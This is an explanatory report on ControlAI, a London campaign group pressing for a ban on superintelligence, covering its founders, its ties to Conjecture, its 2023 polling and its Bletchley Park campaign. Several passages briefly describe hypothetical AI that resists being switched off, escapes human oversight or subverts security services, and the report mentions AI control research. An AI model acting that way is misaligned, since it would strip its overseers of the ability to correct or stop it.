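# ControlAI: its founding, its leadership and its turn to a ban on superintelligence

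## What ControlAI is and the terms it uses

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded in London in October 2023. It asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all tasks, because it believes such AI could kill everyone. The group wants national bans first, as a step towards an international agreement. According to *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's homepage in August 2026, it briefs lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. It also works with journalists and video makers and helps members of the public write to their representatives. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME magazine on 23 September, Miotti (2026) repeated the demand and urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning.

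In the UK, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for non-profits. In the US, it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that has wide freedom to lobby but cannot offer its donors a tax deduction. Both forms are listed in *About Us*, an older page of its website. Its team had fewer than 15 people in 2025, according to *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 fundraising post by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour. They gave the group about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% on $500 million. They say these odds are mostly gut feeling, and they were writing for possible donors, so the numbers are better evidence of the group's ambition than of its likelihood of success.

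The demand reached the UK Parliament in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with help on the text. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for his support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government does not back the bill. Bills of this type very rarely become law. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

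ControlAI is unrelated to the technical research field called "AI control", despite the similar name. Researchers in that field design safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, that should hold even if an AI system is working against its developers. ControlAI lists no technical research among its activities.

### The terms

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, has no settled definition. The plain sense above is close to the one journalists use. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI vastly more capable than humans. An example would be a system able to do all the research of a leading AI company without human help and then design its own, stronger successor.

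ControlAI's definitions of superintelligence vary. Its homepage defines superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", while its older campaign pages describe systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". In 2026 the group worked with Sobel on an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The amendment's definition, recorded in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. A fourth definition, in ControlAI's draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

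These wordings set very different thresholds. A system could be more powerful than any one nation and still fall well short of all humanity combined. The draft law leaves out the comparison with human intelligence, so a system that could disable police and military networks might qualify even if it were useless at medicine or mathematics. It would be easier to argue in court about what a system can do to those networks than about whether it is more intelligent than humanity. But a system that meets this test is already dangerous, so the draft also covers what it calls precursors, including computing power, skill at cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

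Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. For example, a superintelligent system might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival and resist every attempt to switch it off. Writers on the subject often use the broader term "existential risk", or "x-risk", which usually also covers disasters that people survive but never recover from. ControlAI bases its case on extinction risk. It argues that nobody has a method for containing or controlling a superintelligent system, that such a system could arrive before 2030, and that the danger is the same wherever someone builds it.

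The other three terms belong to the group's early campaigns. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications. GPT-4, for example, powered OpenAI's own chatbot and many other companies' products. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* defines foundation models as general-purpose models with capabilities that their developers cannot predict. Most definitions leave out unpredictability, and including it makes the definition partly an argument for regulation. The final EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model".

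ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video that is made without the consent of the person it depicts and that a reasonable person would take for real. An example would be a phone call in the cloned voice of a company director, telling an employee to transfer money. This definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes digital doubles that actors have agreed to, which many people would call deepfakes.

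A responsible scaling policy is a company's commitment to add safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability, while it continues to build stronger ones. "Scaling" means training models with ever more data and computing power. A company might promise, for example, to guard its model files against theft before it releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards can be seen as a restraint, but ControlAI focuses on the continued scaling. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* concludes that such policies would leave companies free to increase the power of their models without limit.

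### The setting in 2023

ControlAI was founded in 2023, when warnings about AI had spread beyond specialists and become front-page news. In March of that year, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. One signatory was Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, the London company where Miotti worked before ControlAI. Conjecture does research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

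The second warning was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published on its website. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it on 30 May. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. Critics said that some of the signatories were still funding the research they warned about, and that their companies stood to gain if the public believed AI was more advanced than it was.

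The May statement proposed no policy, which helps to explain why both company heads and their critics could sign it. ControlAI has relied on it ever since. The text that the group asks UK lawmakers to support opens by referring to the statement, and the group states in its homepage headline that top experts rate the extinction risk from AI "on par with nuclear war". The wording suggests that the headline is based on the May statement. If so, it slightly overstates what the signatories said. They asked for AI to be among the world's priorities, alongside nuclear war, but did not estimate how large the risk was or how the two dangers compare.

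Meanwhile, the UK government was planning an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject was "frontier AI", the official name for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The participants included the US vice president, a Chinese vice minister and the president of the European Commission, according to the law firm White & Case. Before the summit, the government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including capability scaling, according to *AI Safety Summit* by the law firm Burness Paull. ControlAI started work in the same weeks as these preparations.

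Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate organisation with a few billboards of its own, told its followers in October that ControlAI was running larger campaigns in London. It also reported a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% of respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. So the idea of a ban was in ControlAI's material from its first weeks, long before it became the group's only cause.

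### Timeline

Most of the dates below come from ControlAI or its founder. Miotti gave the October 2024 dates in comments on an online forum, and ControlAI says it began systematically briefing UK lawmakers on superintelligence in November 2024. One date on the group's website looks wrong. ControlAI heads its page about the Bletchley Park campaign "Nov - Dec 2023", but October and early November fit the events better. The summit ended on 2 November, and the group says on the same page that it formed in October, in the run-up to the summit.

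| Date | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Miotti founds ControlAI | Miotti and colleagues; Campaign for AI Safety describes its London campaigning that month |
| October to November 2023 | Campaign on the Bletchley Park summit | ControlAI, adjusted to fit the date of the summit |
| November to December 2023 | Campaign on foundation models in the EU AI Act | ControlAI |
| December 2023 to June 2024 | Campaign against deepfakes | ControlAI |
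| October 2024 | Miotti publishes *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence, and co-writes *The Compendium*, a guide to the argument that it could cause extinction | Miotti |
| End of 2024 | ControlAI begins to work only on extinction risk from superintelligence | Miotti and colleagues; ControlAI dates the UK briefings from November |
| March 2025 | ControlAI launches the Direct Institutional Plan | ControlAI |
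| 8 September 2026 | Sobel introduces the bill to ban superintelligence | Stan |

ControlAI calls its present method the Direct Institutional Plan: it tells lawmakers and the public plainly about extinction risk and asks them to act on it. The two texts of October 2024, which set out the case for preventing superintelligence, appeared after the last of the short campaigns and before the group began systematically taking that case to Parliament in briefings.

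### What the sources can show

ControlAI's own pages are the best evidence of what the group asked for and how its wording changed. They are weak evidence that a campaign produced the results listed under "achievements", because a group that raises money on its results has a reason to claim them. Public documents, such as summit papers and laws, can confirm what happened and when, but they seldom record who brought it about. Some also cover only a narrow period or activity. The lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists ControlAI with a Washington address, income from donations and no spending on lobbying between February and December 2025, but doesn't show what it did in Germany afterwards. Participants can explain motives that no document records, but they do so after the event and often in the middle of a quarrel. Miotti's list of dates, for instance, was a reply to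 a critic who had accused the group's leaders of presenting the risk deceptively. Outside assessors, as in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* from 2026, can examine whether the outreach works, but they depend largely on the people who were in private meetings for accounts of what happened there.

Most figures about ControlAI come from the group itself. It says that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024, and that its campaign has the support of more than 125 lawmakers in the UK and more than 30 in Canada. Outsiders have little way to check the number of briefings. The count of UK supporters is more reliable because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names them, so anyone can count or contact them. "UK lawmakers" includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs. They support a short text calling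 for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a lawmaker could sign without wanting a ban. ControlAI reported more than 110 UK supporters in its review of 2025, and Miotti and his co-authors used both 110 and 120 in a single post a few months later, so a total is of little use without a date.

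## Founders, leaders and the link to Conjecture

### Who founded ControlAI, and when

ControlAI says that Andrea Miotti alone founded it, in October 2023. Its staff page lists only him as "Founder & CEO", and he describes himself the same way online. Other accounts give the month as November or also name as founders Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with him.

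Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists Leahy as co-founder and adviser from November 2023 and marks the entry as confirmed with 95% confidence. A language model produced that rating in April 2026 after checking a single source, which said that Leahy co-founded the group in November 2023. The rating shows that the claim was made, but it is not separate evidence that the claim is true.

November is almost certainly too late a date for ControlAI's founding. Campaign for AI Safety described ControlAI's London campaigns to its followers in October, and Leahy was already working with the group before the Bletchley Park summit opened on 1 November, calling for a pause on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Two careful writers might give different months because an organisation can start work some weeks before it registers as a company.

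Leahy's and Alfour's roles are harder to establish. Leahy campaigned with the group from its first weeks and ran the company where ControlAI's founder had worked, so "co-founder" may be a loose description of real help. But ControlAI does not call him one. Its website profile, *Connor Leahy*, credits him with founding two other organisations and gives his only title at ControlAI as US Executive Director. If he had also founded ControlAI, the profile would be an obvious place to mention it. The clearest description of Alfour comes from the podcast Clearer Thinking, whose *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025) introduced him as a co-founder of Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI.

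The evidence therefore suggests that Miotti alone formally founded ControlAI, in October 2023, with Leahy as a close early ally. The registration papers would name the first directors but would not show whose idea the company was.

### Andrea Miotti

Andrea Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture before he started ControlAI. His profile on ControlAI's website omits that job, so it doesn't show that he and the head of the US office had been colleagues. It focuses on his media appearances, including in TIME, the Guardian, Nature and the BBC.

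In 2023, the year he founded the group, he wrote in TIME that preventing extinction from AI would take strong international coordination. In October 2025 he called in the same magazine for a global movement to prohibit superintelligence. In March 2026 he gave evidence on the subject to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and in May he appeared on BBC News and wrote for The Spectator.

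Miotti has said it would be "completely fine" for ControlAI to wind down once it had won. He expects that somebody would still have to maintain the institutions that enforce a ban, but leaves open whether that would be ControlAI or a new organisation. He says that if superintelligence were no longer a threat, he would spend more time on his other interests, which include extending human lifespan and updating political institutions for modern technology.

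### Connor Leahy and EleutherAI

Leahy, a German-American AI researcher, first became known for making AI models freely available. In 2019, while a student, he tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI was withholding because it was concerned about misuse. He announced that he had succeeded, but later acknowledged that testing errors had made his model look much better than it was. He had planned to publish the full model, but others persuaded him not to. He released it a week after OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

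In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord, to build an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Within a year they had published The Pile, a large collection of text for training models, and GPT-J, then the largest open model of the GPT-3 type. EleutherAI's models were among the earliest open-source large language models. ControlAI calls them the first, but OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full before EleutherAI existed.

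EleutherAI's leaders argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study. The open models helped those researchers, but also helped anyone who wanted to build products or stronger models. Some people who shared Leahy's worries about AI later criticized this part of his record.

### Gabriel Alfour

Alfour trained in theoretical computer science, designed a programming language and ran Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. He became worried about AI after using GPT-3, and met Leahy after joining EleutherAI.

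Alfour's reasons for concern differ somewhat from ControlAI's usual case. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he said he had worried about the speed of technological change before he worried about AI, and that he sees AI mainly as a way of speeding up all other technology. He asks people to imagine a graph of the area that the largest affordable bomb could destroy over time. At some point the area covers the whole Earth, and survival then depends on institutions that can stop anyone from setting the bomb off. Alfour believes today's institutions could not do this, because many of them were designed when people travelled by horse. He would be very worried even about AI with no goals of its own, and he thinks AI that acts independently adds a second danger.

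This broader view is closer to some of ControlAI's early work than to its present campaign. In the same interview Alfour said that deepfakes and the worst of social media should be illegal, and ControlAI's third campaign was about deepfakes.

### Conjecture, 2022 to 2026

Leahy, Alfour and Black founded Conjecture in London. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Conjecture* (2022) dates the company to 2022 and describes most of its early staff as former members of EleutherAI. Others put the start in late 2021, when the first four people were already at work.

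The company was a for-profit business, which its founders believed would let them raise money quickly while keeping the freedom to do alignment research. They raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors in technology companies. According to the EA Forum, the investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Another investor was Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos, the cryptocurrency Alfour had worked on.

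Much of Conjecture's early research was in interpretability, the study of how an AI model works internally to produce its answers. One line of work used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal signals into simpler parts, many of which a person can recognise and name. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher lists helping to start the boom in this technique among the achievements of that period. Larger laboratories later used sparse autoencoders widely, so Conjecture seems to have had some influence on the field, though this account of its role comes from a participant. The company also published "simulator theory", the idea that a language model is better understood as a system that can imitate many characters than as a single agent with its own aims.

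From late 2022, Conjecture moved to a new programme called cognitive emulation. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, described it as a way to build AI whose abilities have known limits. Developers would divide a task into small steps that resemble human reasoning, build a reliable component for each step from language models and ordinary software, and combine the components to do harder tasks. A person could inspect each step, and the system would do only what its users told it to do. Leahy called this the problem of control and distinguished it from the harder problem of alignment, which he said nobody had solved.

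Leahy wrote that the components would work with "perfect accuracy", but he gave no test results. He also thought the idea could be a business, because companies want software that reliably follows instructions. He reported that Conjecture was already working with its first large customers. Several interpretability researchers had left after the change of direction, and the company had about 20 people in February 2024. Leahy was then more certain than ever that it had found a way forward.

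Conjecture lasted about two more years. In December 2024 it published a plan for what it called cognitive software, and in March 2026 Leahy wrote in a retrospective that the project was coming to an end. He also wrote that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, to direct its work in the US. By then Miotti had been running ControlAI for more than two years.

### What the link consists of

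The strongest evidence of a link is the people who have worked for both organisations. At least four have done so.

| Person | At Conjecture | At ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti | Policy work | Founder and chief executive |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and chief executive until 2026 | Adviser, then head of US work from 2026 |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founder | Adviser |
| Adam Shimi | Ran Refine, a 2022 programme for new alignment researchers | Policy researcher |

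Leahy, Alfour and Miotti also all helped write *The Compendium* in 2024. Leahy and Alfour gave evidence to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, three months before Miotti did. Alfour has had a good deal more influence on ControlAI than the word "adviser" normally suggests. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan, explained in public why the group changed its focus, and co-wrote its $50 million budget plan with two others.

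Miotti, too, treats the three men's public work as a common effort. He answered the charge of deception by listing the dates of public statements about extinction by "us". Two of these were speeches by Leahy, one to members of the House of Lords in September 2023 and the other in a Cambridge Union debate that October. Leahy was still running Conjecture when he gave both speeches, and ControlAI did not yet exist when he gave the first.

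In June 2023, before ControlAI began, Conjecture's leaders wrote that anyone who wanted to stop companies racing to build powerful AI should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it. Four months later, ControlAI, whose founder came from Conjecture, was polling the public about such a ban. A ban is now ControlAI's main position, but this overlap does not prove that Conjecture planned the group.

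Much less is documented about money and premises. ControlAI's description of itself mentions no grant from Conjecture and no shared office. Leahy does not mention ControlAI in his 2024 account of Conjecture's first two years, although he wrote it four months after ControlAI began. He says there that Conjecture had advised politicians and influenced global policy, but it is unclear whether he was counting any of ControlAI's campaigns. It is also unclear when he and Alfour became advisers, whether ControlAI paid them, and whether they had any formal say in its decisions.

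Torchbearer Community is the third venture that Leahy and Alfour have in common. Leahy co-founded it while he was still running Conjecture. It organises members of the public to press for laws on the dangers of advanced AI because, in its view, lawmakers need to hear from ordinary citizens as well as technical experts. ControlAI similarly has local "Citizens Chapters" that its supporters can join. The two organisations overlap in people and methods, but this does not show that one controls the other.

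### Leahy's work in the United States

Leahy now lives in Washington and leads ControlAI's work there. ControlAI says he has briefed the governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore on extinction risk. It does not say which officials he met or how many of the meetings took place while he was at Conjecture.

ControlAI reports that since mid-2025 it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The briefing total counts a junior aide the same as a senator, and the message total can include several from one person. The US work also began most of a year before Leahy took charge, so some of the total is the work of staff who were there before him. The group describes the work as strictly non-partisan and says it seeks out lawmakers across the political spectrum.

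### Legal form, staff and money

ControlAI is a UK company limited by guarantee, so it has members rather than shareholders, and they promise to pay a small fixed sum towards its debts if it closes. It is also a US 501(c)(4), which does not have to publish its donors' names, so outsiders can learn little about who funds its campaigns.

An older staff list on the group's website has nine names, with Miotti at the top. Mathias Bonde was head of advocacy and Sophie Toura led operations. Leticia García Martínez was the senior policy adviser for the UK, and Max Hernandez-Zapata was the policy adviser for the US. The others, Shimi, Max Winga, Tolga Bilge and Max Salmon, worked on policy and campaigns. The list is undated but leaves out Leahy, so it probably comes from before March 2026. It also doesn't include a board. Even at its 2025 size, the team was small for an organisation working on legislatures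 in four countries.

Miotti says that the size of the team matters less than its method. By his account, the people who began the work with lawmakers in each country had no political contacts and at most a few years' experience in policy. He expects later recruits to do at least as well, because they inherit a tested briefing and can point to the lawmakers who have already given their support. This is plausible for the UK, where ControlAI started with no supporters and now has a long public list of them. It is less certain for other countries, whose lawmakers may not care much what members of the House of Lords think.

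The group has well-connected allies. When Keir Starmer was prime minister, the former defence secretary Lord Browne and the former environment minister Lord Goldsmith led a call by more than 100 parliamentarians for tighter rules on AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, have endorsed the campaign on ControlAI's homepage, though this does not make them advisers to the organisation.

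The role of Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, is less clear. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, published by Fortune on 30 July, reported that she was "leading the charge" through ControlAI but did not give her a job title. In her comments to him, she also stopped short of the group's demand for a ban. She wanted serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". On this evidence, she is a leading supporter in Parliament and should not be listed among the people who run the organisation.

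The best-known funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names him as one of ControlAI's backers but does not say how much he gave or when. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023, and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he has backed both campaigners and AI companies. Without a list of donors, outsiders cannot tell whether ControlAI depends on a few rich people or many donors of moderate means.

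### The 2023 critique of Conjecture

In June 2023, four months before ControlAI began, two anonymous writers published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. They advised people to work at most other AI safety organisations instead, and advised funders to withhold funding until the company had dealt with their concerns. The writers judged most of Conjecture's published research to be low quality, and they feared that investors would push the company to put profit before safety. These two concerns have little to do with ControlAI, which does no technical research and has no investors.

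Their complaints about Leahy matter more, because he now leads the US office. The critics wrote that he told each audience what it was most likely to find persuasive. They cited a safety researcher who recalled Leahy saying that he would stress products to investors, although the company worked mainly on safety. They also pointed to his mistaken claim about GPT-2, but accepted that he had corrected it publicly. Finally, they blamed him for adding to the race between AI companies, because the founder of Stability AI, an AI developer that releases its models, had recruited much of his first team through EleutherAI.

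The charge closest to ControlAI's work concerned Conjecture's dealings with government. The critics had heard that Conjecture overstated its standing among AI safety researchers when talking to officials, and that its outreach was losing goodwill with policymakers. They worried that alarming messages would make it harder for others to be heard. Miotti did policy work at Conjecture and went on to build ControlAI around the same kind of activity. But the critics said that their sources had asked for confidentiality, and they did not describe any meeting in enough detail for anyone to check. The charge is a reason to ask questions about ControlAI's briefings, but it is not evidence of what happens in them.

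Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece. They said that much of it came from private discussions with funders in August 2022 and was out of date, and that its vague references to private conversations made a detailed answer impossible. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak, and noted that they had already said so in public. They thought the real disagreement was about strategy. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting the companies building powerful AI, and its leaders believed that this had damaged their reputation among effective altruists.

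The critics replied that more than 90% of their material came from public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone, removed some details about the company's plans and kept their main conclusions. They also said they shared many of Conjecture's worries about the leading AI companies, so the disagreement over strategy does not fully explain the critique. One reader thought the critics had been far too confident for outsiders, but after a long exchange accepted that a warning against working at Conjecture was fair and objected mainly to the wording. Another agreed that the research needed more rigour but did not find the attack on Leahy's character convincing.

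ControlAI has since built a long list of named supporters among UK lawmakers, which weakens one of the critics' predictions, that blunt warnings about extinction would generally put politicians off. The list does not show what other lawmakers thought after a briefing, or whether the group made things harder for anyone else.

ControlAI's own honesty has also been questioned. The critic whom Miotti answered with his list of dates also accused the group's leaders of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other matters. Miotti asked for specific examples and replied that extinction was on the group's homepage and in the campaigns that lawmakers had publicly supported. That is a good answer for the period since late 2024, but his list, which he offered as just a few examples, has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, the year in which ControlAI campaigned on the EU AI Act and on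 deepfakes.

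## The Bletchley Park campaign checked against the press and summit documents

In its first campaign, ControlAI tried to stop the governments at Bletchley Park from endorsing responsible scaling policies as the way to manage the most powerful AI. The group's website dates the campaign to November and December 2023, but all the summit coverage it lists appeared in October, before the summit opened on 1 November.

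### How a responsible scaling policy works

The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the summit, describes these policies at length under the name "responsible capability scaling". A company first assesses a model's risks before training it, and again before release. It then sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it will not accept without extra protection. It might decide, for example, not to release a model that makes fraud or cyberattacks much more likely. For each threshold, the company chooses test results that would show a model has reached it. These should be clear enough for different observers to agree. The company also commits in advance to particular safeguards, such as tighter security or monitoring for misuse. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to pause development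 or release. If they are ready, it assesses the remaining risk and may carry on.

A model can pass a threshold before anyone notices, so the officials suggested setting the thresholds low enough to leave a margin. They also advised companies to tell the government when a model reached a threshold. All of this was voluntary, and the officials wrote that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

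ControlAI argued that scaling policies only looked cautious and would let companies scale up "without limits or guardrails". It was wrong about guardrails, because a scaling policy consists largely of them. Its complaint about limits is much stronger. The policies set no ceiling on capability, so a company that meets its own conditions can always go on to a more powerful model. The company also writes the conditions, judges whether it has met them and can revise them later. The officials doubted that any set of tests would reliably detect every risk, and they warned that the agreed safeguards might be too weak. Anyone who believes, as ControlAI does, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system would still object to a policy that lets companies approach one in careful stages.

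ControlAI's alternative appeared that October in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). The paper called voluntary commitments from companies "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to extinction risk. It proposed an international consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a global cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would be the same for every company, however good its safeguards. Miotti listed both ControlAI and Conjecture as affiliations, so he may still have had a post at Conjecture when the campaign began.

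Leahy made a similar argument to the press. In the Guardian article *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*, Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported that he expected governments to agree on a style of regulation that would let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked. He accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the summit. He was one of about 100 people invited to it.

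The government argued that the scaling policies made companies prepare for dangers in advance and plan to stop if the preparations fell short. On this view, a scaling policy is a conditional pause. Anthropic put scaling policies first in its reply to the government's questions, a letter of 5 October that it later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). Some people who shared ControlAI's fears also supported the policies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, called their publication "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare them and push for better ones, or for governments to make them binding. He saw the policies as a step towards regulation, while ControlAI feared that governments would accept them as a substitute for it.

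Policies of this kind have since become partly compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not limit how capable their models can be.

### Press work and advertising

ControlAI lists eight pieces of British coverage between 20 and 30 October, including articles in the Guardian, the Sun, the Daily Star and the i newspaper. Miotti also appeared on GB News on 29 October, and the next day the Daily Mail published an article in which he urged leaders to resist the big technology companies.

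Several of the headlines were about a one-in-four chance that AI would destroy humanity. The Sun attributed the figure to a "tech boss". On its campaign page, ControlAI gives a range of 10 to 25% and presents it as an admission by all the major AI companies. One executive's estimate is much weaker evidence than such an admission would be, since people in the industry disagree widely about the odds.

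Less is known about the advertising. Campaign for AI Safety mentioned ControlAI's larger London campaign directly after its own billboards, which suggests posters or something similar, but it gave no locations, costs or slogans. It did report that ControlAI was asking for strict limits on scaling and an international organisation focused on safety, both of which Miotti and Wasil's paper also proposed.

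### The October 2023 poll

The polling company YouGov questioned 2,086 UK adults online for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023. It weighted the answers to represent the adult population, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. The group announced the findings a week before the summit in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The table describes the proposals in ControlAI's words, which paraphrase YouGov's questions.

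| Proposal, as ControlAI describes it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | Not given |
| Making companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Regulating the creation of AI models (as opposed to their deployment) | 71% | 9% |
| Limits on AI models that nobody currently understands | 69% | 11% |
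| An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | Not given |
| Slowing down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

The wording matters most for the proposals about superhuman AI. ControlAI reports 60% support for a treaty, for preventing superintelligent AI from emerging, and for preventing AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities. These could be separate questions with the same result or three paraphrases of one question. They differ in meaning, because an AI system could be smarter than a typical person and still be far from superintelligent. When Campaign for AI Safety repeated the 74% figure, it left out the word "rapidly", which turned support for slower progress into support for a permanent limit.

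Every regulation in the poll won a majority. People often agree with proposals that an interviewer puts to them, particularly on subjects they have thought little about, so the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. The most popular measure was the ban on deepfakes, which became the subject of the group's third campaign. The treaty ranked near the bottom, though well over half of respondents supported it.

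Other polling also found that people were worried about AI. In a survey that the UK Government (2023) published, Deltapoll questioned 1,090 UK adults between 9 and 13 October, and the largest group thought AI had more risks than benefits. ControlAI did not commission that survey, but it measured concern about AI, not support for a ban. Support for a ban seems to have been stable, as ControlAI and YouGov again found 60% in favour of prohibiting smarter-than-human AI in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

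ControlAI was thus asking about a ban on superhuman AI from its first month, but its public campaign had a narrower target, the endorsement of scaling policies. Two of the four achievements it claims concern that endorsement.

### Front-page coverage

ControlAI's first claim is that it made AI "a frontpage topic of discussion among journalists in the UK". The coverage existed, but the group's list of articles does not show which were on front pages. A national newspaper could well have run a story about a one-in-four chance of destruction on its front page.

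ControlAI is much less likely to have made AI a front-page topic, because it already was one in the spring. According to ITPro Today's *Doom Is on the Agenda* (2023), Sunak announced the summit in June, days after the Statement on AI Risk, when policymakers were in "a state of panic". A meeting of world leaders and technology executives would have drawn reporters without the campaign. The Guardian also had a separate reason to quote Leahy, whom it introduced as the head of Conjecture and a guest at the summit. ControlAI probably added to the coverage and drew some of it towards extinction and the influence of companies.

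### The endorsement of scaling policies

The second claim is that ControlAI "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies, and that even the prime minister refused to use the term when explicitly asked to.

The government was promoting the policies. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the technology secretary asked companies for their safety policies in September, before ControlAI existed. The companies published them on 27 October, the same day the government described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into practice. ControlAI went further, stating that all the major companies were pushing for it, although seven of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did publish safety policies.

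The government continued to discuss the subject at the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session on what developers should do "to scale capability responsibly". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day, records that participants in her session credited companies with significant progress on these policies. They also concluded that the policies had to improve within months and were "just the baseline", and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate. A day later, the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded that summit participants had welcomed the paper on safety processes and had pressed all leading developers to publish more such policies.

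This is qualified support, and the qualification is close to what ControlAI wanted. But it was not a reversal, because the government did not withdraw its support. There is also no good reason to credit ControlAI with the qualification. Sunak had already said on 26 October that companies should not mark their own homework, and he gave national security as one reason why governments had to test AI themselves.

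The story about the prime minister is hard to check because ControlAI does not say who asked him, when, or what he replied. He did not use the term in his speech on 26 October. Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* reports that at the summit he repeated the line about homework and said that regulation had to follow scientific evidence. Even if he did refuse to use the term, this would reveal little about policy, because his officials were using "responsible capability scaling" for much the same idea. He might have avoided the phrase simply because it was the title of one company's document, the "Responsible Scaling Policy" that Anthropic had published in September.

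### The Bletchley Declaration

ControlAI also says that it ensured the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the communiqué, known as the Bletchley Declaration, on 1 November. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions neither scaling nor scaling policies, so the group is right about the wording.

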